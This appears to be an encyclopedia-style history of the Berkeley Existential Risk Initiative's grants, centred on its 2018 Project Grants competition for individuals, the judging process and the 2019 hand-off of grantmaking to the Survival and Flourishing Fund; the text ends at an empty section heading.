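# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's individual and project grants, 2017–2018

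## How BERI came to make grants, 2017 to early 2018

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that supports people working to reduce existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly discussed examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

BERI began making grants in September 2017, at first to other organizations. In 2018 it ran an open competition for individuals. Winners received Project Grants, which covered a salary and expenses for a defined piece of work. BERI stopped most of its grantmaking in 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started that year with money from BERI, took over the grants to organizations, but BERI had not decided what to do about its grants to individuals.

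### A helper for university researchers

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. He ran the charity as a volunteer while working full-time as a researcher in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. According to its *Transparency* page, BERI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity under US tax law.

Many existential risk researchers work at universities, which can take a long time to hire a contractor or pay for an odd job. Critch thought a small charity outside the university could do these things quickly, and for several research groups at once. In a 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, BERI offered researchers "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support".

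BERI began with modest jobs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff could not help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer, who took over the group's website from a student and usually made changes the same day they were requested. BERI hoped to add a machine learning engineer, a typesetter and an illustrator, and would have stocked the office with snacks if it had had more money. It tried out new contractors on small projects, typically for two months, before trusting them with larger ones. For the time being, it worked only with AI safety researchers because its leaders knew that field.

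Giving money to researchers was a minor part of the proposal. It mentions grants to sponsor visiting researchers, and money for workshops, courses and conferences, as possible uses of extra funding. It contains no plan for a program of grants to other charities.

Two grants paid for BERI's start. The earlier came from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of several funds that pool donations from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where money does the most good. Critch asked for $50,000. According to its *March 2017* payout note, the fund paid $14,838.02 on 21 March because that was all it had, and the rest came from a group of donors called the EA Giving Group and from a personal charitable account. The manager's reasons were candid and fairly thin: the basic idea made sense, the manager knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and checking in a year or two would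 give some sense of how helpful BERI had been. The manager had not looked much into whether someone else would have funded it.

Open Philanthropy's grant was far larger. When BERI applied, it had roughly $50,000 available, counting pledges and a $5,000 loan. In July 2017 it received $403,890. The sum matches two lines of BERI's budget for the following year and a half: $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. The grant did not cover the further $245,810 BERI had suggested for expansion, and none of the grant money was meant for BERI to give away. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* justifies the grant on the grounds that academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, and that BERI was valuable insofar as it could supply that help.

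### The turn to grantmaking

Two months later, however, on 25 September 2017, BERI announced a grants program and its first two awards, of $100,000 each, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). This is according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the most complete account of this period, which Issa Rice first compiled, mainly from BERI's own blog posts and monthly activity updates.

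Both organizations were known in the field. MIRI (2017) described itself as a research nonprofit in Berkeley whose mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. FLI was already a grantmaker. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI invited individuals and small teams to propose research on AI risk in 2015, in the first round of a $10 million program funded by Elon Musk. BERI's 2018 open call for such projects was therefore not the first in the field. Through early 2018, BERI's program gave grants only to organizations.

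| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Not specified |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | Not specified |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | Not specified |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
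| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | Not specified |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of the website LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | AAAI | $5,000 | Spring symposium on AI and society |

The entries come from Timelines Wiki, and MIRI's own statements confirm the ones about MIRI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the first $100,000. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) confirmed the second, though it called the donor the Berkeley Existential Risk "Institute". MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) named BERI correctly and placed it among the largest donors to a fundraiser that raised $2.5 million. The amounts for FLI, CFAR and AAAI come only from the timeline, which cites BERI's announcements and updates for each.

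In the October newsletter, MIRI thanked "the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Jaan Tallinn" for the grant. Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, later became the main funder of BERI's grants to organizations, and the wording suggests that he had a part in the program from its first month.

In December 2017, Tallinn gave about $5 million to the grants program, roughly twelve times what Open Philanthropy had paid for staff and services. BERI also received two unrestricted donations of $100,000 each that month, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation.

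BERI took in $8,278,780 in 2017 and spent $668,662, leaving it with net assets of about $7.6 million, according to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of BERI's tax return on a website that republishes nonprofit filings. The gifts and grants described so far add up to about $5.7 million. The other roughly $2.6 million in revenue must have come from other sources, which are hard to trace because BERI names donors only with their permission.

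BERI gave CFAR three grants in these first months, totaling $1 million of the $1,375,000 in the table. CFAR is a nonprofit that, in Open Philanthropy's description, develops "cognitive tools" and teaches them to people and groups working on large problems. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for BERI's own staff six months before, also recommended $1 million for CFAR in January 2018, spread over two years. In April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, which had no specific plans yet, and put Anna Salamon of CFAR in charge of it as a volunteer.

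### Computing Grants

On 1 December 2017 BERI announced a second, experimental program, the Computing Grants. Timelines Wiki gives the date of the announcement but not the rules on who could apply. Its entries, which run to April 2018, include no awards under the program, and no recipient is confirmed. The name suggests that BERI meant to pay for computing time, which machine learning researchers need for their experiments and small research groups may struggle to afford. Any individual researchers who benefited may have received help in kind, as CHAI did with its web developer, rather than money to live on.

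### The BERI Support Fund

By the end of 2017 BERI held several million dollars for grants, and its executive director, Andrew Critch, worked there about one day a week. (For 2018, Siviq's *Andrew Critch* lists Critch as unpaid executive director and board chair, working 7.7 hours a week.) In two 2017 essays on "deserving trust", Critch argued for acting in a way that merits the trust society has already extended, whether or not one's reputation is at stake. An October 2017 post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and oversight referred readers to both essays.

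The BERI Support Fund was established as a separate body in January 2018. According to Timelines Wiki, the fund "creates more oversight of grant making", though the wiki's compilers added the question "how?" in brackets.

According to Siviq's copy of its first tax return, for 2018, the fund was a Type I supporting organization, a kind of charity that exists to support another charity and is controlled by it. BERI could appoint most of the fund's directors. The fund had its own board, a conflict-of-interest policy with annual disclosures, and a clause in its statement of purpose that ruled out support for charities controlled by one of its donors. The clause would stop a rich donor from passing money through the fund to an organization the donor ran.

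The arrangement looks weaker as a check on BERI's own judgment. The board had three members. Critch was president, and the treasurer, McKenzie Ashkie, was also paid by a related organization, presumably BERI. Only the secretary, Raymond Arnold, reported no hours at a related organization. The fund had no employees, and BERI did most of its administrative work. The fund would have needed a different board to serve as an outside body that could refuse BERI's choices. BERI may have intended some further procedure, such as a second vote on large grants, but the return lists none.

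The fund also had no bearing on the grants in the table. In its first year it received one gift of property worth $1,532,801, sold it at a small loss, and made no grants. It had opened some grant investigations but finished none. Its expenses were about $1.1 million in 2019. According to Siviq, it had given away everything it had left by the end of 2021. BERI reported the fund's closure in its return for 2022, which Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reproduces.

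### No cash grants to individuals yet

BERI had been paying individuals since its first months, but as staff and contractors. In October 2017 the *EA Newsletter* (2017) carried BERI's advertisements for a machine learning engineer, a project manager and an operations assistant. When BERI opened the 2018 competition, it distinguished contractors, who do tasks that somebody else chooses and supervises, from grantees, who propose their own projects and carry them out with much less oversight.

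There is no sign that anyone received a cash grant of that second kind before the competition. BERI presented its call as the first round of Project Grants and wrote that it "kicks off" a larger Individual Grants Program, its name for grants to people rather than organizations. Every recipient on the timeline up to that point is an organization. The accounts for 2017 also leave little money for unrecorded awards. The grants in the table for that year total $470,000, about 70 percent of BERI's spending. If they all fell within that year's accounts, the remaining spending was just under $200,000, which had to cover staff, contractors and running costs.

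A small early payment to a researcher remains possible, though it would have been an exception. The totals in the 2017 return do not separate grants to individuals from other spending, and the first months of 2018 have no separate accounts. BERI's *Semi-annual report* (2018) includes a plan to provide personal assistants to researchers and advocates, to save their time, and a request to hear about small initiatives that BERI might fund. But until the middle of 2018, no BERI program openly offered a salary to a person pursuing a project without an organization behind it.

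## The 2018 call for projects and how applications were judged

Rebecca Raible posted BERI's call for Project Grants on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, on 8 June 2018. Applications closed about three weeks later, on 30 June. Jaan Tallinn had given money for BERI's grants to both individuals and organizations, according to a BERI notice copied into Milan Griffes's *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (2019).

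### Who could apply

BERI wanted work of value to its mission from individuals who "would need less oversight than a typical contractor". Organizations could not apply, but small groups probably could, because BERI described the wider Individual Grants Program as open to "individuals or teams of individuals", as quoted in Jameson Quinn's *EA grants available (to individuals)* (2019).

The call gave five examples of projects that BERI could imagine funding:

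- writing a book, a research paper or other materials
- providing operations support, for a set time, to people or organizations already working on existential risk
- making a high-quality educational video
- starting a reading group for science and engineering students concerned about existential risk
- organizing a conference, talk or workshop

The first item covers research and books, and the other four cover teaching, organizing and support. None of the five is specific to AI, although BERI at first worked only with AI safety researchers. The second example is close to what BERI's contractors were already doing for CHAI, except that the grantee would choose whom to help.

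BERI was open to other ideas as long as the applicant could explain how the project would improve civilization's long-term prospects for "survival and flourishing". This test was loose enough that a reading group might pass it by arguing that one of its members could go on to do important research, a claim that a committee would find hard to check.

People from any country could apply. BERI ran the process in English and expected to fund only people with a working command of the language. The call did not require a degree, a publication record or previous work on existential risk.

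BERI had in mind both people with jobs, who would cut their hours to work on existential risk, and people without such commitments, who would work on it in their free time. Most of the detailed rules concern people with jobs.

### How much a grant could pay

BERI expected most budgets to combine a salary with project expenses. For someone working full time on a project, it capped the total budget at $300,000 a year and the salary portion at $150,000 a year. It reduced both caps proportionally for part-time work.

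| Share of full time | Maximum total per year | Maximum salary per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (one day a week) | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 40% (two days a week) | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 100% | $300,000 | $150,000 |

The call gives only two examples, both with a $60,000 limit. That limit covered the whole grant for someone working 20% time, but only salary for someone working 40% time, who could receive up to another $60,000 for expenses. The caps were annual rates, so a full-time project lasting six months could receive at most $150,000, including $75,000 in salary.

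BERI counted one eight-hour day a week as 20% of full time, so full time was 40 hours a week. Over 52 weeks, the salary cap works out to about $72 an hour for both part-time and full-time grantees.

The lower cap was the effective limit for projects with few costs besides the person's time, such as writing a book. Only projects with substantial other expenses, such as a conference or a professionally made video, could get near the higher cap.

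A grantee could also ask BERI to hold back part of the grant and spend it directly on the project. BERI might then pay a contractor to help, or reimburse the grantee's costs under BERI's purchasing rules. The grantee would not receive that part as income. Someone who instead took $120,000 as a lump sum and spent half of it on a conference might have to show a tax office that the conference money was not personal income.

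The caps were high relative to the budget. BERI set aside $750,000 for the whole round, though it might adjust that amount depending on the quality of the applications. This would cover two and a half full-time grants at the maximum, or five people on the top salary with no expenses. To fund more people than that for a year, the committee would have to favor part-time work or applicants who asked for less than the maximum.

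### Hours, employers and intellectual property

BERI would not fund anyone whose combined commitment to BERI and other employers exceeded 50 hours a week. A person with a 40-hour job could add a one-day grant, for a total of 48 hours, but would have to cut the job to 34 hours or less to take a two-day grant. The rule presumably guarded against people taking a salary for two days a week and doing the work late at night or not at all.

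Applicants who needed to work less for their employer had to negotiate this openly, and BERI asked for written notice that the employer agreed to the reduction for the length of the grant.

This is why the competition had two phases. In the first, people applied online and could ask one or two others to send a recommendation by the same deadline. In the second, which was to begin by 31 August, BERI would notify the top applicants and a shortlist of reserves, and give the top applicants time to make arrangements with their employers. If a top applicant could not get both the hours and an acceptable agreement on intellectual property within four weeks, a reserve might take the place. If the second phase had begun on 31 August, the list of winners could have stayed open until late September.

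Intellectual property also had to be settled, because many employment contracts give the employer rights to what its staff write or invent, sometimes even outside office hours. A grantee could ask to run the project as a collaboration with the employer, which made sense if the employer had useful equipment or colleagues. The employer then had to treat the grantee as an independent collaborator during the hours the grant covered.

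If the applicant's employer was a university or a public charity, BERI gave up all its rights in the results to that employer. It did this to simplify the applicant's negotiations, and because it saw other charities building up knowledge about existential risk as a good outcome. A university researcher who wrote software on grant days therefore didn't have to fear a three-way dispute, though the university might end up owning the software.

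BERI wrote that it could not make the same concession to other kinds of employers. It did not explain why, but the likely reason is that US law bars a charity from using its funds to enrich a private business. A software engineer at a company could still apply and attach an offer from their employer with terms favorable to BERI and its mission. The selection committee would consider the offer in the second phase.

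The rule put people in industry at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their projects. An engineer might have to get an employer to make concessions on both hours and ownership, while an academic needed a concession on hours at most. A company's lawyers might well take longer than four weeks to approve an unusual contract for one employee's side project, and the engineer's place could then go to someone lower on the list. The call has no special provision for people without an employer, who had nobody to negotiate with.

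### Failure and repayment

Grantees had to either finish their projects or send BERI a frank report on the difficulties they met and what they learned. BERI planned to assign a Grant Investigator to each project to make sure the grantee met the terms, but the call does not specify how often the investigator would be in touch.

BERI reserved the right to ask for its money back after a project failed, but only if it concluded both that the grantee had not made a strong effort and that the lessons of the failure had little value. BERI added in the call that it valued exploratory work and considered failure a generally acceptable result of an ambitious project.

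An anonymous commenter on the forum welcomed the program but objected to this clause. The commenter suspected that much of the program's value would come from giving people enough financial security to take on worthwhile projects, and argued that a real chance of having to return the money after six or twelve months would destroy a disproportionate part of that value. The commenter asked whether regular check-ins, perhaps monthly, could assure grantees that they were doing enough.

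BERI replied that it was quite unlikely to ask anyone for a refund. It would try to choose people of integrity who would make an honest attempt. It expected several projects to fail and thought the lessons would probably still justify the cost. It offered grantees who remained nervous monthly or quarterly check-ins, or an agreement in advance on what would count as a strong effort, and it invited other suggestions.

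The offer of an agreement in advance is the stronger part of the reply, because it addresses the clause's vagueness. The assurance that refunds would be rare is weaker, because even a small chance of one could put off applicants without savings, for whom a salary made the most difference. A contractor keeps the pay for hours worked even if the project comes to nothing, but a grantee who had lived on the salary for a year would have to pay any refund from savings or later earnings, and BERI alone would judge whether the effort had been strong. Grantees also had to request the protections, and asking for a definition of "strong effort" before starting work may look like a bad sign to a funder.

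BERI did need some remedy, because it had chosen to supervise grantees lightly and, without the clause, would have had little recourse against someone who took the salary and did nothing. Fixed check-ins for everyone, with payment in installments, would have limited what either side could lose, but they would also have taken staff time.

### The committee as BERI planned it

BERI announced that an anonymous committee of at least three people would choose the winners. Each member needed at least a year of experience in leadership, management or research at an institution devoted to humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. At least 21% of the members had to come from outside BERI.

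BERI's minimum percentage of outsiders has a modest effect on a small committee. A committee of three or four needs only one outsider, while a committee of five needs two, because one in five is only 20%. On a committee of three, the other two members could outvote the single outsider. The board of the BERI Support Fund had a similar makeup.

In a field where many people know each other, anonymity lets a reviewer turn down a project by a friend or future colleague without having to answer for it later. But it also kept applicants and donors from checking whether a reviewer had a personal or professional tie to a winner. Such ties were likely because BERI required reviewers to have worked in the field. The call contains no rule on what a reviewer with a conflict of interest should do, although BERI may have had an internal rule.

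The committee was to rank the projects and fund them in order until the money ran out. Following this rule strictly can be a poor way to spend a fixed budget. A $300,000 project ranked first would use two-fifths of the money, even if the next ten projects were nearly as good and cost $30,000 each. The problem is smaller if reviewers consider cost when ranking, or if they can offer an applicant part of the amount requested.

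### How the judging went

BERI received 55 applications, according to *Project Grants Program*, a summary of the results on Grantable, a website for people seeking grants. The figures on the judging come from this summary, which has at least one error. It lists organizations among the eligible applicants, which contradicts BERI's own description of the program.

The committee had three members, the minimum that BERI had promised, and they stayed anonymous. They spent about 77 hours on the review, or 1.4 hours per application. If all three read every proposal, each had about 28 minutes for it on average. The reviewers also contacted references, consulted advisors and asked some applicants for more information, and the 77 hours may include that work. They probably dismissed the weakest proposals quickly and spent longer on the rest. Even so, 77 hours is a light review for a budget of $750,000,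 since each hour of work covered nearly $10,000 of the budget.

Grantable lists nine criteria, which the committee did not treat as exhaustive. Four of them concern people:

- the applicant's abilities and past achievements
- the quality of the applicant's earlier work and its similarity to the proposed project
- the competence of the references and what they recommended
- the applicant's record of commitment to "long-term futurist causes"

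The other five criteria concern the project and its funding: its likely and potential impact, its cost-effectiveness, its possible downsides, its fit with the terms of the round, and what would happen if BERI did not fund it. Including cost-effectiveness suggests that the ranking was less crude than the call implied. Downsides matter because a project meant to reduce a risk can add to it, for instance by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. The last criterion helps BERI avoid paying for work that would go ahead anyway.

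The emphasis on people suits a program with little supervision, because when nobody directs the work, the best evidence of how it will go is what the person has done before. But it disadvantages newcomers. The call was open to people with no history in the field, and one of its examples was a reading group for students, yet a talented outsider with a good idea would score poorly on commitment to futurist causes and might know nobody whose recommendation the reviewers would value. The call also did not list the criteria, so an applicant who relied on it could not know that a record of such commitment would count.

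References may have mattered more than applicants expected. The call made recommendations optional, but Grantable lists references as a required part of the application. Both may be right if the form asked for the names of contacts and let applicants choose whether to have anyone send a recommendation in advance. In that case, applicants who had none sent would have had less support on file when the committee began to read.

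The selection committee also had less power than the call suggested. It could only recommend projects, and both BERI's First Grant Fund Committee and BERI's board of directors, which Critch chaired, had to approve them. The selection committee's outside member or members therefore had a say in the ranking, but BERI made the final decision. This is normal for a charity, because its directors are responsible for how it spends its money. After approval, BERI notified the applicants, drafted grant agreements, paid out the money and told the winners how it would track their projects.

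BERI found that the forms it sent to references had been unclear, and it planned to improve them. The committee also thought that the criteria might change in future rounds, and BERI saw a need for other improvements to the application process, but Grantable gives no details of either. The unclear forms probably mattered, because reviewers had so little time for each application that they had to rely on references when they did not know the applicant, and a confusing form makes a reference's answers harder to interpret.

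## The grants awarded and what came of them

BERI made 18 grants from the 55 applications, totaling $799,465, about the same amount it had given CFAR that January to help buy a venue. According to Grantable, the source for the round's totals, the grants ranged from $1,900 to $150,000. The mean was about $44,400.

The grants totaled $49,465 more than the planned $750,000. BERI had reserved the right to adjust the budget to the quality of the applications, so the committee may have found more good projects than it expected. The committee was also supposed to fund projects in ranked order, and the excess is only a little more than an average grant, so BERI may instead have gone over budget to fund the last project in full.

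BERI's expenses in 2018 were $3,839,522, according to Siviq. The round would make up about a fifth of that if BERI recorded all the grants in that year's accounts. It may have recorded some in 2019, since it might not have finalized the list of winners until late September and still had to draft the grant agreements.

### How BERI spread the money

The largest grant was $150,000, half the maximum the call allowed for a year of full-time work. It would have covered a year at the maximum salary with nothing left for expenses, or six months at the maximum rate for both. At most five people can have received that much, because six such grants would exceed the $799,465 total. If only one person did, the other 17 grants averaged about $38,200.

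An average grant would pay the maximum salary for about three and a half months of full-time work, or for a day and a half a week over a year. So many of the recipients must have worked part time, had short projects, or asked for much less than that salary.

Small grants made sense for a program with so little supervision. BERI expected several projects to fail, and because it spread the money over 18 grants, a typical failure would cost it only a small part of the budget. But a small grant gives the recipient less of the financial security that the anonymous commenter on the EA Forum had hoped for. Someone with modest living costs might manage for a year on $44,400, but a software engineer in Berkeley would probably have to keep a job.

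### Recipients and projects

The names, projects and individual amounts of the 18 recipients are unconfirmed, so none of the $799,465 can be matched to a particular person. BERI may well have published a list. Grantable describes the program as apparently international "based on grantee locations", which suggests that its summary drew on information about individual winners. Grantable's "example grants", which include $1.52 million to MATS Research and $250,000 to Stanford University, come from BERI's tax return for 2024 rather than the 2018 round.

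Grantable does list the program's areas of work, without saying how many grants or how much money went to each. Four of the eight areas concern AI:

- alignment and safety, which includes getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend
- policy and governance
- timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities, and technical progress
- modeling uncertainty, which could help an AI system recognize when it is likely to be wrong

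Another area is global catastrophic risks from technology, which is broad enough to include engineered pandemics. A further area is prediction platforms, websites where people estimate the chances of future events, in this case those that bear on existential risk. The last two areas are community building for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, and community building for existential risk researchers. The latter includes "circling", a group conversation practice in which participants talk about what they are feeling and noticing in the moment.

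The narrowest of these labels, such as circling and prediction platforms, probably describe actual grants. There is little reason to list them for a general existential risk program unless BERI had funded such a project. Broad labels such as AI policy are weaker evidence, since a website for grant seekers might include them to help people search.

If the list is representative of the winners, the grants focused more on AI than the call for applications did, since none of the call's five examples was specific to AI. The difference could be due to who applied. It could also be due to the judging, because reviewers had to have worked at institutions concerned with humanity's long-term future and gave credit for a record of commitment to such causes. The topics of the 37 rejected applications would help settle this, but Grantable does not list them.

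It is also unclear what the larger grants paid for. Grantable lists conference attendance, computing, training and individual research among the expenses BERI covers. A $1,900 grant would be about right for a trip to a conference, and a $150,000 grant most likely paid a salary, but that salary could have gone to a researcher, a programmer building a prediction platform or a community organizer.

The Circling grant is the one most likely to puzzle an outsider. One could argue that existential risk research is a small field whose members depend on one another, so better working relationships could improve a lot of research at once. But the chain from a good conversation to a lower risk of extinction is long and hard to check. BERI's test for projects was loose enough to allow such a grant.

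The Long-Term Future Fund made similar grants. Its *April 2019* (2019), covering a round of similar size, lists $30,000 to Eli Tyre for projects in rationality and community building, out of $875,150 distributed. The fund's managers also recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout and raising productivity among effective altruists and people concerned with existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve the fund's grants, did not approve this one because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. Lee submitted a revised version in the next round. Such requirements may be one reason BERI put its committee's choices through two further approvals.

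### What the grants produced

The available evidence doesn't firmly link any paper, software, event or report to the round, though the grantees may have produced a good deal. The best evidence would be a credit in the work itself, such as a line in a paper thanking BERI for a Project Grant. A grantee's later job or publications would be much weaker evidence, because the committee chose people partly for their past achievements, and such people tend to keep achieving things whoever funds them.

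Under the terms of the call, BERI should have received a report on each unfinished project, but it is not confirmed to have published any of these reports or an evaluation of the round as a whole. The annual reports on BERI's transparency page, which describe all of its activities, begin with 2020, so they do not cover the period when most of the winners would have been working. The page also lists financial statements for 2017 and for 2019 onward, but none for 2018.

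Tax returns would not identify the individuals who received grants. US charities must name the organizations that receive larger grants, but for individuals they have to report only the number of recipients and the amounts, grouped by type of grant.

BERI's return for 2021, as reproduced by Siviq, shows that it was still administering three project grants that year. The return does not give the year of the awards, but if they dated from 2018, a sixth of the winners still had open grants about three years later, perhaps because their projects were long or because they were spending the money slowly.

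BERI also recovered $21,056 from grants it had made in earlier years. There is little basis for connecting this with the repayment clause that had worried the commenter. The money may have come from BERI's many grants to organizations, and a grantee can return unspent funds without having failed. Even if all of it came from the 2018 winners, it would be less than 3 percent of what they received.

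Outside assessments of the results are missing too. The commenter was judging the terms of the competition, before BERI had chosen any winners.

A list of good papers and events would not show how many of them BERI had made possible. The committee considered what would happen to each project without BERI's money, but it had to rely on predictions, partly from applicants and references who had reason to stress the need. A better test would be to follow up the applicants who narrowly missed out, especially the reserves BERI planned to shortlist. If most of them had found other funding and done the work anyway, BERI's money probably made less difference than the winners' output would suggest. The case for the program would be stronger if most had dropped their projects. The comparison would be rough, with only 18 winners whose projects had little in common, but it would have taken little more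 than an email to each of the reserves a year or two later.

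## The 2019 hand-off and what became of grants to individuals

About a year after the competition, BERI announced that it would stop making grants to 501(c)(3) organizations from Jaan Tallinn's donations. It planned to hand this grantmaking to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from itself. Griffes posted the notice on the EA Forum on 27 August 2019. Critch would oversee the change and would probably stay on as an independent advisor to Tallinn. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work to reduce existential risk through other grantmakers.

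The hand-off did not apply to BERI's grants to individuals, which Tallinn had also sponsored. BERI said it would continue to administer "collaboration-specific" individual grants and had not made a final decision on "when or whether" to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in fall 2018.

The collaboration-specific grants were presumably for people working with a research group that BERI already helped, such as CHAI, so a researcher with ties to one of these groups might still get a grant. Someone without such ties who wanted to write a book or start a reading group had to wait for BERI to decide.

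The notice left the competition with BERI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could not pay individuals directly. People in the field soon described SFF as having taken over most of BERI's grantmaking. That is fair when measured by money, most of which had gone to organizations, but it can suggest that SFF took over the competition too.

BERI seems never to have held a second Project Grants round. It had called the 2018 competition its "first," but Grantable lists results for no other, and the three project grants still open in 2021 could all have come from the 2018 round. It is not confirmed that BERI ever announced a decision against holding another, so the idea may have lapsed.

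### Possible reasons for the change

The notice gives no reason for the hand-off, and no later explanation from BERI or Critch is confirmed. The circumstances suggest a few.

Moving the grants elsewhere let BERI concentrate on its original work of providing services to university researchers. The move may also have suited Critch, who had played a key role in making the Tallinn-funded grants but worked at BERI only part time. He could still advise Tallinn after the move.

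BERI also needed donations for itself. While it was distributing Tallinn's money to other charities, it could hardly compete with them fairly for it. Once other people judged the applications, BERI could apply too, and by July 2022 it had received more than $1.6 million from SFF, according to EA Forum's page on BERI. BERI benefited from the separation, but this doesn't show that it wanted the separation for that purpose.

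These explanations do not account for why BERI hesitated to make grants to individuals. The workload may have discouraged it from running another competition, since reviewing dozens of applications and drafting many small grant agreements takes far more work than making one large grant to a charity. But BERI already had the staff to pay individuals and was used to doing so, which may be why it kept the grants that were connected with its collaborations.

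### A new fund for charities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started with about $2 million from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which made grants to charities and was funded by Tallinn's donations. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund" because it organizes applications and assessments while donors decide where to give. It also has some money of its own in a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity whose holder recommends where the money goes.

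The first round opened less than two weeks after Griffes's post. Habryka (2019), in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, invited applications for grants totaling $1 million to $2 million. Three days before the deadline, the organizers said they had not received many applications and encouraged more people to apply.

Six assessors, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls Recommenders, took part, and five agreed to be named, including Critch. The grants listed in SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) total $2,010,000 for 20 recipients, with $920,000 from SFF and $1,090,000 directly from Tallinn. The list covers most of the round's recommendations, and SFF warned that practical difficulties might prevent some of the grants.

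Some of the money was for past recipients. CFAR, which Critch had co-founded, was to get $200,000, and AAAI was to get $30,000 for the conference on AI, ethics and society that BERI had supported in 2017. SFF did not publish each Recommender's scores with the results, so it is unclear whether Critch's opinion affected CFAR's grant.

The round used a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each Recommender estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. For example, a Recommender who thinks a research group badly needs its first $50,000 but could make only modest use of another $50,000 would enter a high value for the first sum and a lower one for the second. Given an imaginary budget, this Recommender would give the group $50,000 and then fund an applicant with a more pressing need.

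The donors, whom SFF calls Funders, make similar estimates about the Recommenders. A Funder can give more weight to the choices of Recommenders whose judgment they trust more. The Recommenders and Funders then use a spreadsheet to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and their combined estimates produce a suggested amount for each applicant. In the 2019 round, the Funders could adjust these amounts at the end.

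The S-Process suits a fixed budget better than the strict ranking BERI planned in 2018, because it determines how much each project gets as well as which projects to fund. An expensive project can receive enough for its most valuable part, which leaves money for cheaper projects.

The S-Process tends to favor applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the Funders could still make the grant without it. One enthusiastic Recommender can therefore greatly help an unusual proposal, such as an individual might submit. In 2019, however, individuals could apply only if a charity would take the money for them.

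### Applying without a charity

Habryka said people outside established charities could either found a charity or find a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without charitable status. University researchers already had a suitable recipient, since their universities usually count as charities. The EA Hotel, which housed people working on effective altruist projects, was still trying to get charitable status when the first round was about to close, and someone asked on the forum when the next round would be.

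A reply under Habryka's post attributed the restriction largely to the legal and logistical difficulty of sending money to individuals. SFF's donor-advised fund may partly explain it, because US tax law penalizes grants from such accounts to individuals.

A person could still receive money through a sponsoring charity. Tallinn's share of the first round included $20,000 for Jason Crawford, paid through the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. But a sponsor has to be willing to take responsibility for the money, and newcomers may not know a charity that would.

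SFF opened its next round in early 2020, with $0.8 million to $1.5 million for charities. The announcement mentioned "initial plans" for a round with more grants to projects and individuals, but nothing concrete.

A sister body called Survival and Flourishing (SAF) followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2*, due in September 2020, suggested that individuals without a charity consider applying to SAF for an individual grant. The fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2*, due in August 2021, repeated the suggestion.

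SAF later changed its name to Survival and Flourishing Projects (SFP), according to the edit history of the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* directs projects without an "institutional home" to SFP for smaller grants and service contracts. BERI had also paid people for specific work in its early years.

According to an undated listing on the effective altruism movement's website, *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, SAF and SFF had overlapping leadership but no formal relationship. Generally, only SAF made grants to individuals and only SFF made grants to public charities. SAF could pay individuals because it had its own sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, and operated as one of its projects. That charity also acted as the receiving charity for two organizations in SFF's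 first round.

SAF was probably the result of the plan for grants to individuals, although no announcement connecting the two is confirmed. SAF's recipients, its total spending, and whether or when it stopped taking applications are also unconfirmed.

SFF's advice to people without a charity changed over the years:

| Round | Planned total | SFF's advice to an individual without a charity |
|---|---|---|
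| Late 2019 | $1–2 million | Join a charity, found one or find a sponsor |
| Early 2020 | $0.8–1.5 million | The same, with a separate round possible later |
| Late 2020 | $2.5–3 million | Consider SAF for an individual grant |
| Late 2021 | $8–12 million | Consider SAF for an individual grant |
| 2026 main round | $14–28 million | Agree terms with a fiscal sponsor before applying |

Individuals could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had helped pay for BERI's start. In EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), the fund's managers said they would keep concentrating on small projects and individuals. They thought the fund had an advantage there, because private donors could not easily make grants to individual researchers and large grantmakers were less active in small grants. The fund may have been the closest substitute for someone who had missed BERI's 2018 deadline.

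### BERI since the hand-off

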